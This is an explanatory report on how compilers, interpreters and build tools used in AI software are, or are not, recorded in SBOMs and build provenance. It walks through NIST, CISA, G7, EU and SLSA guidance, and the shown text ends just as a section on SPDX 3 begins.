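# Recording compiler, interpreter and build tool versions in the supply-chain records of AI software

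## How AI software is built and what a build record is

A build record lists the inputs, tools and settings used to make a piece of software. Developers keep such records, much as manufacturers keep batch numbers, so that they can work out which products a fault or tampered part has reached. Attackers have also targeted the build itself. SLSA, an industry specification for protecting builds, explains its purpose with examples such as the SolarWinds case, in which the attacker compromised the company's build system and planted code that added malicious behaviour during each build. AI software involves more tools than most programs do, and some of them run only after the software has reached its user.

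### From source code to a running program

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C++ or Python. A processor can execute only machine code, a sequence of numeric instructions that differs from one family of processors to another. A compiler translates source code into machine code before the program runs, usually file by file, and a linker then joins the translated pieces with libraries (collections of ready-made code) into a single program. An interpreter instead reads the program and carries it out directly, so it must be present every time the program runs. Large projects have thousands of source files, so their developers use a build tool, such as CMake or Ninja, to determine which files need compiling, in what order and with which options.

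These programs and the libraries they use make up a toolchain. A toolchain can turn the same source code into many forms. Compiler options set how aggressively the compiler rearranges code for speed, which processor it targets and whether it adds protective features, such as a check that stops the program when an overlong input has overwritten part of its memory. A useful description of a build therefore includes, along with the compiler's name, its version, the features switched on and the settings, and preferably a fingerprint of the compiler's own file. Here, "toolchain data" means all of these details.

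*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner bodies, defines a build as compilation, interpretation or any other process that makes source code executable. This definition covers Python programs, which do not need to be compiled before release, but it does not account for the parts of an AI system that do not start as source code.

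### The layers of an AI service

Suppose a company runs a chat assistant using a language model it has downloaded. The model's developer publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine the model's answers. The company runs the model with vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models, on Linux servers with NVIDIA GPUs, chips that perform thousands of arithmetic operations in parallel.

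The company's own code and much of vLLM are written in Python, so the top layer needs a Python interpreter, which is itself a program compiled from C. Python works well for handling requests and bookkeeping but is far too slow for the arithmetic, which is done by PyTorch, a framework for building and running neural networks. PyTorch is used as a Python package, but building it from source requires Python 3.10 or later and a compiler that supports the 2017 version of C++ (on Linux, gcc 9.4.0 or newer, or clang). Support for NVIDIA hardware also requires CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs, and cuDNN, its library of neural-network operations. Most users install a ready-made package instead, so the code they run was produced by someone else's compiler on someone else's machine.

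PyTorch's build instructions also specify its tools loosely. Environment variables switch whole features on or off. For example, setting USE_CUDA to 0 leaves out NVIDIA support. The build uses whichever copy of nvcc, NVIDIA's CUDA compiler, it finds on the machine's search path. On Windows, if the build finds Ninja, it uses it with the latest installed Microsoft compiler. Two people can therefore follow the same instructions on the same source code but use different compilers, and the source code won't show which compiler each person used.

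According to NVIDIA's *NVCC*, the nvcc command coordinates a compiler, a linker and two assemblers. A CUDA source file can mix code for the ordinary processor with code for the GPU, and nvcc first separates the two. It sends the ordinary code to a conventional C++ compiler, which must already be on the machine and which the developer can choose with an option or an environment variable. The GPU code goes through a compiler that produces PTX, an assembly language for an abstract GPU, and then through an assembler that turns PTX into machine code for a particular generation of chips. Other options control optimisation and the handling of floating-point arithmetic. A build record that lists only "nvcc" would therefore omit at least one other compiler and all the settings the developer chose.

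PyTorch runs on top of libraries that NVIDIA supplies as finished binaries, including cuDNN and the matrix-multiplication library cuBLAS. The chat company can record their version numbers but cannot observe which compiler NVIDIA used.

Another compiler, called a model compiler, works on the neural network itself, which is essentially a graph of mathematical operations. It generates code for the target hardware and merges neighbouring operations into single GPU programs called kernels. This reduces the time spent moving intermediate results in and out of GPU memory, which is wasteful when operations run one at a time. In an example from PyTorch, an addition, a multiplication and a sum become one kernel.

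PyTorch compiles models with torch.compile, which Govedič, Zou and colleagues describe in *Introduction to torch.compile and How It Works with vLLM*. A front end, TorchDynamo, traces the Python code and extracts its operations into a graph. When it reaches a step it cannot handle, such as saving a file, it closes the graph, lets that step run normally and starts a new graph. A back end, TorchInductor, then optimises each graph and writes new source code for it in C++ or in Triton, a language for GPU kernels, which other compilers then translate. TorchInductor can also choose among several libraries for matrix multiplication and tune how much data each kernel handles at a time. vLLM adds its own rewriting steps. One merges an activation function with the conversion to a more compact number format that follows it, which raised throughput by up to 8 percent.

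### Three events that all go by the name of "build"

Engineers use "build" for quite different events in the life of this service, and these events may happen months apart and in different organisations.

| Event | What goes in | What does the work | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling the libraries | C++ and CUDA source code | gcc or clang, nvcc, a linker, CMake | Binary packages such as PyTorch |
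| Training the weights | Data, model code, starting values | A training program that runs on the compiled libraries | Files of numbers |
| Preparing the model for deployment | The weights and the model's graph | A model compiler such as TorchInductor or TensorRT | Code or an "engine" file for particular hardware |

Compiling a library is a build in the traditional sense. With care, developers can often make it reproducible, so that anyone who repeats it with the same source, tools and settings gets the same output bit for bit.

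It is less clear whether training counts as building. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a profile published by the US standards institute NIST, separate the two. They write that developers can apply the usual methods of tracking versions and lineage to the source code that defines a model's architecture, but that these methods have limits for the final weights, which exist only after training and fine-tuning. Elsewhere in the profile, they refer to the frameworks and pipelines "used to build the model", which treats training as a build. Either way, compilers affect the weights only indirectly, through the libraries that carry out the arithmetic.

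TensorRT, an NVIDIA product that does a similar job to torch.compile, shows why preparing a model for deployment counts as a build. According to NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works*, its builder takes a trained model, times the available kernels for each layer on the target GPU, selects the fastest and writes the result to a binary file called an engine. The result also depends on build settings. If the developer limits temporary memory, for example, the builder skips kernels that need more and may choose slower ones. NVIDIA also warns that loading an engine from an untrusted source is equivalent to running untrusted native code, because the format has no sandbox. An engine is a compiled program with the weights inside, although many people would call it "the model", so it is as reasonable to ask about its compiler as about any other program's.

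### Compilation after release

A traditional compiler runs before the developer ships the product, while a just-in-time compiler runs on the machine that executes the program, either at startup or while the program runs.

Every NVIDIA GPU driver contains a compiler for PTX, the assembly language of CUDA. Developers can include PTX in their binaries alongside finished machine code, and if a binary has no suitable machine code for the GPU it runs on, the driver compiles the PTX. NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* gives the example of an application compiled in 2018 for Turing GPUs that can run on a Blackwell GPU in 2025. Its developers could not have recorded the tool that generated its final machine code, because neither the Blackwell GPU nor a driver for it existed when they built the application.

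vLLM treats the model in a similar way. On its first start on a server it compiles the model and saves the results in a cache, and later starts reuse them. vLLM guarantees that all compilation finishes before the server accepts any requests, so users do not notice it. On Amazon's own AI chips the chain is longer. There, as AWS documents, vLLM converts the model's graph into the format of XLA, another model compiler, and passes it to a compiler named neuronx-cc, which writes a separate binary for each combination of input length and batch size. The chat company is therefore running compilers on its production servers, whether or not its engineers think of themselves as building anything. An optional mode of torch.compile even requires a conventional compiler there, according to slides from PyTorch Conference Europe's *Accelerating PyTorch Models With torch.compile's Cpp Wrapper Mode* (2026).

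Servers with the same environment can share the cache, and Govedič and colleagues recommend generating it once and distributing it when a service adds machines on demand. The distributed cache is then a small software release, and tracing the origin of its binaries requires a record from the server that made them.

Developers can do some of this compilation before release. PyTorch's documentation page *torch.compiler* (2023, updated since) describes a function called precompile, which captures a model's computation in advance and writes it out as runnable Python source with a cache to speed up loading. The output doesn't include the weights, which the user supplies at run time. Where developers leave compilation to the user's machine, a record made at release cannot be complete, and whoever operates the software has to supply the rest.

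### Digests, signatures and attestations

A digest is a short string that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file. SHA-256, for example, turns the letters "abc" into 64 hexadecimal digits that begin ba7816bf. Changing one letter gives an entirely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to produce two files with the same SHA-256 digest. A digest therefore identifies the exact bytes of a file, which a version number can't do because anybody can put any version number on any file.

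A digital signature ties a file, usually through its digest, to the holder of a secret key. If a library's maintainers sign a release, a user with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder signed it and that nobody has altered the file since. According to SLSA's *Software attestations*, a signature alone conveys only a single bit of information, and the signer and user must agree beforehand whether it means "we made this", "this is fit for use" or something else.

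An attestation spells the meaning out. It is a signed, machine-readable statement about one or more files. The skeleton below follows in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a widely used format, in simplified form and with invented values:

```
{
  "subject": [{
    "name": "attention_kernels.so",
    "digest": {"sha256": "ba7816bf..."}
  }],
  "predicateType": "build provenance",
  "predicate": { ...the claims about the file... }
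}
```

The subject identifies the file by name and digest, and the predicate holds the claims. An outer envelope carries the signature, which establishes who made the statement but not whether it is true. An attacker who controls the build machine can use it to sign a false statement.

### Ingredient lists and provenance

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a nested list of the components in a piece of software. The minimum that CISA sets out includes each component's name, version, producer, licence and digest, along with its dependencies. One entry for the chat service might list NumPy as the name, 2.3.1 as the version, NumPy Developers as the producer, BSD-3-Clause as the licence, and the digest. When somebody reports a flaw in that version, the company can quickly search its SBOMs to see whether it uses the affected code.

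SLSA defines provenance as verifiable information about where, when and how an artifact (any file that a build outputs) was produced. In an invented example, a build provenance record could show that build service B produced attention_kernels.so on 3 March 2026 from revision 9f2c of the project's source code, using the command "make release", gcc 13.2 and CUDA 12.8.

An SBOM is usually compared to the ingredient label on food, and SLSA's documentation compares its rules to the food-safety practices that make the label credible. A cake's label lists flour and eggs but not the oven, and an SBOM leaves out the compiler for a similar reason. CISA defines a dependency as a relationship in which one component is necessary for the operation of another. A C++ compiler is needed to build PyTorch but not to run it, so it normally gets no entry. CISA's list does include fields called "SBOM Tool Name"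 and "SBOM Tool Version", but these identify the program that generated the SBOM, not the tools that built the software.

If two teams compile the same library from the same source, one with an older compiler and one with a newer one, their SBOMs will list the same components in the same versions. The digests of the finished library will probably differ, but neither SBOM will show why. CISA wants recipients to be able to conclude that a newly reported flaw does not affect them if the SBOM does not list the component concerned. They cannot safely conclude this about compiler flaws, because a compiler bug can leave faulty machine code in a product whose SBOM is complete by CISA's standard but does not list the compiler.

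Some of the tools used in AI software are also ingredients of the running product. The Python interpreter belongs on the ingredient list because the service needs it to run. In a vLLM deployment, TorchInductor belongs there too, because it compiles the model just in time and is therefore part of the running product. By default, nvcc also links a copy of the CUDA runtime library into the programs it produces, so the product contains part of the CUDA toolkit but not the compiler itself. An entry for any of these shows that the tool or library is present, but not which compiler built the rest of the software or with which features switched on.

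Booth and colleagues suggest that AI developers consider recording the versions and features of their compilers, interpreters and build tools as part of provenance tracking. What could people find out or prevent with such a record?

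## What government guidance asks developers to record

The main official support for recording build tools is a single line in NIST's 2024 AI profile. Booth and colleagues worded it as something to consider and placed it under a task with their lowest priority. They recommend more firmly that developers track the libraries and frameworks used in training. Two international lists of what an SBOM should contain, both published in 2026, have no field for the compiler, and the main EU and US rules on software records do not name it either.

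### Compilers and provenance in the SSDF

NIST wrote the AI profile as a supplement to its Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a catalogue of practices for all software. The SSDF has four groups of practices: preparing the organisation (PO), protecting the software (PS), producing well-secured software (PW) and responding to vulnerabilities (RV). Each practice contains numbered tasks, so PW.6.2 is the second task of the sixth practice in the PW group. NIST gives examples of how to carry out each task, but developers do not have to follow them.

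NIST released version 1.1 of the SSDF in February 2022. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) is a draft of the next version, published in December 2025. It adds practices on continuous improvement and reliable updates, but its change log lists no changes to the tasks on compilers, toolchains or provenance, so for build tools it makes no practical difference which version a developer follows. In slides about the update, NIST gave 31 March 2026 as the deadline for a final version, but version 1.1 was still the final one on NIST's web page *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* when the agency updated the page on 13 April 2026.

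Practice PW.6 deals with compilers, interpreters and build tools, and aims to remove vulnerabilities before testing starts. Under PW.6.1, developers use tools with features that make the finished program safer. Under PW.6.2, they decide which of these features to use and how to configure them, then use the configurations they have approved. Keeping the tools up to date is only an example under PW.6.1, as are auditing unexpected changes to the tools and regularly checking that they are authentic. The examples under PW.6.2 include treating compiler warnings as errors and continuously verifying that builds use the approved settings.

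Neither task tells developers to record which compiler they used, but some of the examples are hard to follow without that record. A team can't notice that somebody has swapped its compiler unless it knows which one it had, and it can't verify its settings without comparing them with the approved ones. An internal log that the team deletes after a month would be enough for both purposes, so PW.6 gives developers a reason to collect toolchain data but not to keep it with the release or pass it to customers.

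PO.3 covers toolchains, which for NIST include security scanners. It asks developers to specify which tools each toolchain must include (PO.3.1), operate and maintain them securely (PO.3.2) and set them up to generate evidence of secure practice (PO.3.3). Under PO.3.2, Booth and colleagues suggest regularly checking the provenance of each tool, which would include the compiler. They also suggest defining toolchains in code, for instance in a file that lists every tool and version to install. Such a file gives developers a partial record of the build with little extra work. However, it lists the tools they meant to use, so it will be wrong if the build picks up a different copy of nvcc from the machine's search path, as PyTorch's build can.

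The tasks closest to record-keeping are in PS.3, which is meant to help developers deal with vulnerabilities discovered after release. Under PS.3.1, developers archive the files and supporting data for each release. Under PS.3.2, they collect, protect and share provenance data for all of each release's components, for example in an SBOM. Booth and colleagues suggest giving this data to customers and the developer's own response teams, and updating it whenever a component changes.

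PS.3.2 can be read to include or exclude compilers. The SSDF takes its definition of provenance from another NIST publication, where it means the history of a system's origin, development, ownership, location and changes, and may include the "processes used to interact with or make modifications to the system". Compilation is arguably such a process. But the task concerns components, and gcc is not a component of the programs it compiles. NIST's only example of a format, the SBOM, also suggests a list of components. A developer who keeps good SBOMs but no toolchain data can therefore reasonably claim to have met PS.3.2.

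### What the AI profile adds

The AI profile settles this question for AI developers, but only as a suggestion. President Biden called for the profile in his 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST still presented the profile as a finished publication in 2026.

Booth and colleagues repeat the SSDF's tasks, modify some, add a few of their own and attach numbered items about AI. The letter before each item's number shows its strength: R for a recommendation (something the organisation should do), C for a consideration (something it should consider doing) and N for a note with further information. Each task also has a priority. High-priority tasks are critically important for the security of AI model development compared with other tasks, medium-priority tasks directly support that security, and low-priority tasks are beneficial but generally no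 more important than most other tasks. The priority applies to the task as a whole, so a low-priority task can still include a recommendation.

| Item | Strength | Priority of the task | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| PO.3.2 R2 | Recommendation | High | Verify the security of toolchains as often as the risk warrants |
| PS.3.2 R1 | Recommendation | Medium | Track the provenance of a model, including the training libraries, frameworks and pipelines |
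| PS.3.1 R1 | Recommendation | Low | Keep track of the versions of tools for creating datasets and training models |
| PW.6.1 C1 | Consideration | Low | Use safer formats for saving models |
| PW.6.2 C1 | Consideration | Low | Record the versions and features of compilers, interpreters and build tools |

Only 5 of the profile's 48 tasks have low priority, including both PW.6 tasks. Booth and colleagues do not explain their rankings, which they describe as a starting point for organisations to set their own. It makes sense to rank securing the toolchain above recording it, since an accurate record of a compromised compiler does not stop the compiler from doing harm.

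In the line on compilers, "features" probably means the ones the developer switched on, since the task is about choosing and configuring features, though it could mean everything a compiler can do. On the narrower reading, a developer could follow the suggestion by writing "gcc 13.2, stack protection on". That record would leave out the optimisation level and the treatment of floating-point arithmetic, which are settings rather than security features, and it would have no digest to show which copy of gcc the developer ran. Booth and colleagues say what to do but not how, and mention that NIST might add examples of methods in a later edition.

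PS.3.2 R1, on training libraries and frameworks, has more weight. A developer who follows it will know, for example, which version of PyTorch was used to train a given model. This supports another recommendation, under a high-priority task, to watch vulnerability databases for problems in the frameworks and libraries used to build models. A warning about one version of PyTorch is of little use to a developer who doesn't know which models were trained with it.

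However, like an SBOM, a record that gives only the framework's name and version doesn't show which compiler and features were used to build the framework. The consideration under PW.6.2 would add that information, at least for whoever compiled the framework. An organisation that installs the ready-made package has to get it from whoever built the package.

Booth and colleagues also changed the wording of PS.3.2. In the 2024 AI profile, they name SLSA alongside the SBOM as a way to hold provenance data, and SLSA's format is designed to describe builds. The 2025 draft of the general SSDF still has only the SBOM as an example, so other developers have no pointer there to a format suited to recording builds.

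In PS.3.1 R1, Booth and colleagues recommend tracking the versions of a different set of tools, the programs that collect text or images before training, clean them and convert them into a form the model can use. For the downloaded model in the chat service, one of these might be a filter that removed duplicate web pages. Tracking a compiler's version is only a consideration, possibly because a compiler can affect the weights only through the arithmetic, while a faulty filter directly changes what the model learns.

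The profile covers sourcing data, training, fine-tuning and evaluating models, and integrating them into other software, but not deploying or operating AI systems. Much of the compilation described earlier happens during deployment or operation, so the consideration does not apply to it. For example, the system is already operating when vLLM compiles the model on the chat company's servers or a GPU driver turns PTX into machine code. Building a TensorRT engine is part of integrating the model if the developer builds it and ships it inside a product, but it is part of deployment if the customer builds it on its own server.

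Even a careful developer will be unable to obtain some toolchain data, such as the compiler used to build NVIDIA's cuDNN. For training data, Booth and colleagues want developers to track provenance when they know it and to document which data has no known provenance. They also want organisations to document any parts of a model that their secure development practices do not cover. Applying the same approach to compilers would mean writing "unknown" for cuDNN instead of leaving the line out, so that later readers can tell that the information was unavailable rather than forgotten.

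### Safer formats for saving models

The other AI-specific item under PW.6 concerns serialization, which converts a model in memory into a file. Booth and colleagues suggest considering mechanisms that reduce or remove chances to insert malicious content into the file. By putting this under a practice about compilers, they treat writing the model file as something like a build step.

The danger is clearest in pickle, a format built into Python that developers have long used to save models. A pickle file contains instructions for reconstructing Python objects, and these instructions can call arbitrary functions. An attacker can publish a working model that also runs the attacker's code when somebody loads it. Formats such as safetensors avoid this by storing only arrays of numbers and a short description of their names, shapes and types, so the file contains no code for the loading program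 to execute.

This measure prevents an attack, whereas a record of the compiler only helps people investigate one. But an attacker can still change the model's behaviour by altering the numbers in a safetensors file, without adding any code. To address this, the profile recommends, under a medium-priority task, publishing cryptographic hashes or signatures for models and their components.

A safe format can't help when the file has to contain a program, as a TensorRT engine does. A company that receives an engine has to judge it by who built it, from which model and with which tools. Provenance therefore matters more for an engine than for plain weights, and the TensorRT version used to build it is an obvious thing to record.

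### The SBOM lists of 2026

The minimum elements that CISA and its partners published in July 2026 consist of 17 data fields, eight of which describe the components. The other nine describe the SBOM as a document: its author, the author's signature, its version, its timestamp, the name and version of its data format, the name and version of the tool, and the "generation context".

The two tool fields refer to the program that generated the SBOM, and no other field covers compilers. CISA added the SBOM tool's version because it can help recipients read and analyse the data efficiently.

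"Generation context" relates more closely to the build. It gives the stage of the software's life at which the author made the SBOM and the data available then, with values such as "before build", "build" and "after build". An SBOM made from PyTorch's source code would have the value "before build", and one that a scanner made from the finished package would have "after build". The value "build" suggests that the author had access to the build while it was running and could probably give details of the compiler, but the SBOM need not include them.

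CISA also wants authors to state when they do not know a piece of required information or are withholding it. This rule applies only to the required fields, and there is no field for the compiler. An author can therefore omit the compiler without comment, and the recipient will not learn whether the author knew which compiler was used.

For AI systems, CISA adds no fields and refers readers to a separate list, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published in May 2026 as *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. Experts from the seven countries and the European Commission worked on it. The list adds 50 elements to the fields for ordinary software, in seven clusters that cover the SBOM itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance.

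Neither the group's definitions of the elements in an SBOM for AI nor its examples mention a compiler, although its description of such an SBOM refers to the "various components used in building an AI system", which could include one. The group defines "SBOM tool name" and "SBOM tool version" as CISA does.

The nearest match is "infrastructure software", which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group defines as the software specifically required to deliver and run an AI system. The group's examples include firmware, package managers, libraries, frameworks and runtime environments. For the chat service, the category would include the Python interpreter, vLLM and PyTorch. It should also include a model compiler such as neuronx-cc, since the service on Amazon's chips cannot start without it. The gcc that compiled PyTorch does not fit, because the chat company needs only gcc's output. TensorRT's builder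 is a borderline case when a supplier runs it in advance, because it is not needed to run the engine but is arguably needed to deliver it.

The group asks only for datasets what tools were used to produce a component, as opposed to what it needs to run. Its "dataset dependency relationship" element lists the software used to create, modify and maintain a dataset, such as labelling and filtering tools. This resembles NIST's recommendation on data tools, but the group did not extend the idea of listing production tools in an SBOM to code. For models, its examples of what a description may contain include the libraries and development frameworks the model depends on, so the version of PyTorch used to train the model could appear there.

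The following table applies the three documents to tools from the chat service.

| Tool and its use | AI profile by Booth and colleagues | Minimum elements by CISA | List by the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| gcc, to compile PyTorch | Consider recording it | No field | No element |
| PyTorch, to train the model | Recommended | No field for training tools | Possible under the model's description |
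| A filter, to clean the training data | Recommended | No field | Covered by the dataset's dependencies |
| Python and TorchInductor, to run the service | Outside the profile's scope when used in operation | Covered as components | Covered as infrastructure software |

A company that followed all three documents would record its data tools, its training framework and the compilers on its production servers. It would record the traditional compiler, which produced nearly all the machine code in PyTorch and the Python interpreter, only if it also followed NIST's optional suggestion.

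### What the law requires

Private companies can ignore all of this guidance unless a law or contract refers to it. NIST offers them its publications for voluntary use. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says its elements are not mandatory, and CISA says its list creates no new requirements.

The EU has gone further by legally requiring SBOMs. As CISA notes, the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of "products with digital elements" to include one in their technical documentation. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. The SBOM must cover at least the product's top-level dependencies, whereas CISA also includes the dependencies of dependencies. A manufacturer can therefore meet the EU requirement without mentioning a compiler.

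The EU's AI Act comes a little closer to requiring toolchain data. Under Annex IV, providers of high-risk AI systems must document the versions of relevant software and firmware and, where relevant, how they used third-party tools during development. A regulator could read "tools" to include a model compiler, or even gcc, but the annex names neither.

From 2022, the White House budget office required US federal agencies to obtain a statement from their software suppliers that the suppliers followed secure development practices drawn from the SSDF. The rule did not require suppliers to disclose the name or version of their compilers. In January 2026, the office withdrew the rule and left each agency to decide what assurance it needs.

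A buyer that wants toolchain data will therefore usually have to ask for it in a contract. Booth and colleagues suggest that the buyer of an AI system agree with its suppliers on who is responsible for each task and how each party will attest that it has done its part. The SSDF's examples also include requiring third parties to provide provenance data for all components of their software. A government department or a large bank could add compiler names, versions and settings to such a requirement. The chat company would find this harder with NVIDIA, and it has no purchase contract with the volunteers who maintain many of the open-source libraries it installs.

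## Where build tools appear in SLSA, SPDX and CycloneDX records

If a supplier agrees to share toolchain data, the buyer can ask for it in an existing format. SLSA provenance has fields that can hold a compiler's name, version and settings, and so do SPDX and CycloneDX, two widely used SBOM formats. All three make this information optional, and each has several places to put it. Two accurate records of the same build can therefore look very different, and one may omit the compiler.

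### The layers of an attestation

SLSA provenance normally comes in an in-toto attestation, which is a signed envelope around a statement whose predicate holds the claims. An in-toto bundle groups several attestations.

SLSA recommends an envelope format named DSSE. Sigstore's *package dsse*, part of the code of an open-source project for signing software, shows that the signature covers more than the message. The signer puts together the following string and signs all of it:

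```
DSSEv1 <length of type> <type> <length of message> <message>
```

The type labels the kind of message. The signature covers this label, so an attacker can't take a message signed as one kind of document and present it as another. The lengths determine where the label ends and the message begins.

In-toto matches the files in a statement only by digest, and their names are optional. The provenance for attention_kernels.so therefore still applies if the chat company renames the file, but it doesn't apply to a different file that an attacker gives the same name.

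The statement also includes the predicate's type, such as SLSA provenance or an SPDX document. A developer can therefore sign a build record and an SBOM separately and list the same library as the subject of both. Anyone who has the library can then use its digest to find both.

### Build levels 1 to 3

SLSA 1.2, the current version, grades builds by how hard it would be to forge their provenance. At level 1, the build platform automatically generates provenance, which may be incomplete and unsigned. Anyone can forge this provenance, but it helps developers catch mistakes, such as releasing a package built from a commit that is not in the project's repository.

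At SLSA build level 2, a hosted platform such as GitHub Actions or Google Cloud Build runs the build, then generates and signs the provenance. Users can detect tampering that took place after the build. At level 3, the platform also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key out of reach of the steps the developer wrote, so a malicious build script can't sign a false record.

A higher SLSA level makes the record more trustworthy but doesn't require it to cover more tools. Level 3 requires no additional fields, and the list of dependencies remains "best effort" at every level. The first draft of SLSA had a fourth level that required the provenance to list all dependencies, which would have included any compiler the build fetched. Version 1.0 dropped that level, and SLSA's maintainers say its requirements may or may not return in a future level 4.

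The SLSA level also applies to a single build, so a PyTorch package can reach level 3 even if nobody has provenance for the gcc that compiled it. SLSA's maintainers chose this rule because developers would otherwise have to start at the beginning of the supply chain and work forward. They also accept that anyone who checks dependencies recursively has to stop somewhere, and give the compiler's compiler's compiler as an example.

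### The provenance fields

SLSA provenance has two halves. One describes the inputs to the build, and the other describes a particular run of it:

```
buildDefinition
    buildType
    externalParameters
    internalParameters
    resolvedDependencies
runDetails
    builder
        id
        version
        builderDependencies
    metadata
    byproducts
```

A verifier is whoever checks the provenance before accepting the software, for example a package registry or the chat company's own deployment system.

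**buildType** identifies the kind of build, such as a GitHub Actions workflow, and readers need it to interpret the parameters. The platform's designers usually define it, and a verifier should check that it matches the expected one. SLSA recommends that the identifier lead to a page describing the build type, and that records omit any value that is the same for every build of that type. If a platform always compiles with gcc 13.2, the version may appear only on that page. Someone investigating an old build then has to rely on the platform's operator having kept the old text.

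**externalParameters** holds the choices of the platform's user, such as which repository to build. SLSA treats these values as untrusted because the user might be an attacker. The provenance must include them, and the list must be complete at level 3. A verifier must check them and should reject any it does not recognise. If a developer selects a CUDA version or sets USE_CUDA to 0 through the platform's interface, that choice belongs here.

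Compiler flags could go here too, but SLSA advises developers to keep them in a file next to the source code, so that checking the source revision also checks the flags. The provenance then contains no flags, so a reader who wants to know whether the developer switched on stack protection has to open the repository at the recorded revision, which is possible only while the repository exists.

When a user submits a build configuration directly, Google Cloud records the build's steps and options, including environment variables. SLSA discourages listing commands in externalParameters because the commands change from build to build, which makes them impractical to verify. But someone tracing a compiler flaw can use such a list more quickly than a link to a repository.

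In SLSA, **internalParameters** holds values that the platform sets. The field is optional, and verifiers need not check it because they already trust the platform. It is meant mainly for debugging, incident response and vulnerability management, so it is a suitable place to record the version of a compiler that the platform supplies.

**resolvedDependencies** lists the artifacts that the build needed. SLSA's definition of a dependency includes build tools, so this is the main place for gcc, nvcc or CMake. Each entry is a "resource descriptor", which can hold a name, an address, a digest and free-form annotations. The *ResourceDescriptor field type specification* requires at least one of an address, a digest or the content itself, but it has no field for a version. The gcc version has to go in the name, the address or an annotation, and its location may differ between platforms. One of the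 specification's examples points to a separate attestation for gcc 9.3.0, so a record can also lead to evidence of how the compiler was built.

At level 2, the developer's build steps may fill in resolvedDependencies, although the platform should document this. The level 3 rule is less clear, because it requires the platform to generate or verify every field but also refers back to the exceptions for level 2. A buyer who relies on this list should ask the platform's operator who writes it. SLSA makes it optional for verifiers to check the entries.

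**builder.id** identifies the build platform, including all the software, hardware and people that users must trust to run the build faithfully. The platform sets it, and a verifier must accept it only together with the right signer. It doesn't record toolchain data directly, but the platform it identifies may be a machine on which the operator installed the compiler.

**builder.version** is an optional list of the platform's own components and their versions. Verifiers need not check it. An operator who provides the compiler as part of the platform could arguably list it there.

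SLSA reserves **builderDependencies** for software that the platform uses to manage builds and that does not affect their output. A compiler does affect the output, so it doesn't belong in this field. The platform sets this field too, and SLSA does not require anyone to check it.

**byproducts** points to extra files from the build, such as a log, that may help with debugging or incident response. Verifiers do not have to read them. A full log from a PyTorch build can show which compilers CMake found and the flags for each file, which is more than any other field is likely to contain. The provenance normally holds only a reference to the log and its digest, so somebody has to keep the log itself.

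SLSA's recommended checks cover toolchain data mainly when the user chose the tool through the platform's interface. If a platform recorded the wrong gcc version in internalParameters, the provenance would still pass these checks. A platform can also add its own field, such as chatco_compilerVersion, but other organisations' software will ignore it.

### A compiler already installed in the build image

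Many builds start from an image, a stored copy of an operating system and its programs, that already includes gcc, so they do not download a compiler. SLSA counts artifacts as dependencies if the build fetched them during start-up or execution, and its format lists them only "if known".

Suppose the chat company compiles attention_kernels.so with gcc 13.2. If its build script downloads the compiler, SLSA's definition clearly covers it, and a good record will have an entry with the address and digest of the gcc package.

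If the company instead tells the platform to run the build in a particular container image, the platform downloads the whole image, and the record lists the image and its digest but has no separate entry for gcc. The digest is better evidence than a version number in one way, because it also covers the libraries around the compiler. But the company can't use it to find which builds used gcc 13.2 unless it has kept the image or a list of its contents. If it deletes old images to save storage and has no such lists, it can no longer tell which compiler those builds used.

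An image may also contain two versions of gcc and several CUDA toolkits. Its digest doesn't show which of them ran, so the log may be the only evidence.

The record is weakest when the platform's operator supplies a standard machine with gcc preinstalled. If the operator regards the machine as part of the platform, only builder.id represents it. The operator can then update gcc without changing the identifier, so two builds with the same identifier and parameters may have used different versions of gcc. To identify the version, a reader would have to compare the build time, which is optional in the record, with the operator's update history. The operator could solve most of this problem by adding the machine image's version to internalParameters.

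All of these records can meet level 3, so a company that wants to find out later which compilers it used needs its own rule, such as running every build in an image it chose and keeping an SBOM for each image.

### Whether provenance should repeat the SBOM

If the build of attention_kernels.so also downloads a library and links it into the result, that library is an input to the build and a component of the product. SLSA's specification does not settle whether it belongs in the provenance, the SBOM or both.

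In *Relationship between resolvedDependencies and an SBOM*, an issue on the project's tracker, ralphbean asked whether the provenance should always contain everything in the SBOM plus the details of the build system, or whether the two lists should never overlap. ralphbean tended to think of resolvedDependencies as the dependencies of the build process. In that view, a good list for a GitHub workflow would give the digests of the actions that ran and ideally identify the machines or their images. ralphbean was less sure whether the list should also include the libraries that a build pulls in, possibly hundreds of them, or whether SLSA had deliberately left the choice to implementers.

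The specification's wording supports the longer list, which includes libraries as well as build tools. SLSA defines the field as artifacts "needed at build time" and describes it as valuable to record anything that could affect the build if an attacker compromised it. Both libraries and compilers fit that description. However, the maintainers describe SBOMs as fine-grained and provenance as coarse. Completeness is also only best effort, so a platform that leaves out every library still conforms.

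Keeping the lists strictly separate would be awkward for CUDA software, because one toolkit supplies both a compiler and a runtime library, which is a component. The greater danger for compilers is that neither document lists them. The SBOM's author may leave out gcc because it is not a component, and the build platform may leave it out of the provenance because nobody requires a complete list. Some duplication seems better than an omission, since a program can merge duplicate entries by digest but can't restore a missing one.

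According to SLSA's *What's new*, the working draft of the next version adds a Dependencies track and a build environment track. In the draft format, each third-party dependency gets its own attestation when an organisation brings it in, and a release's SBOM refers to these attestations. Unlike a resource descriptor, each attestation must include the dependency's name and version. The format would therefore record gcc's version if a company brought it in as a separate package, but would not automatically do so if gcc arrived inside an image.

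### Build tools in SPDX 3

SPDX began as a format for lists of packages and licences, and version 3 extends it to builds, AI models and datasets (SPDX, 2024). An SPDX 3 record is a graph whose elements, such as packages, files, builds and people, are linked by named relationships. The specification groups related definitions into "profiles".

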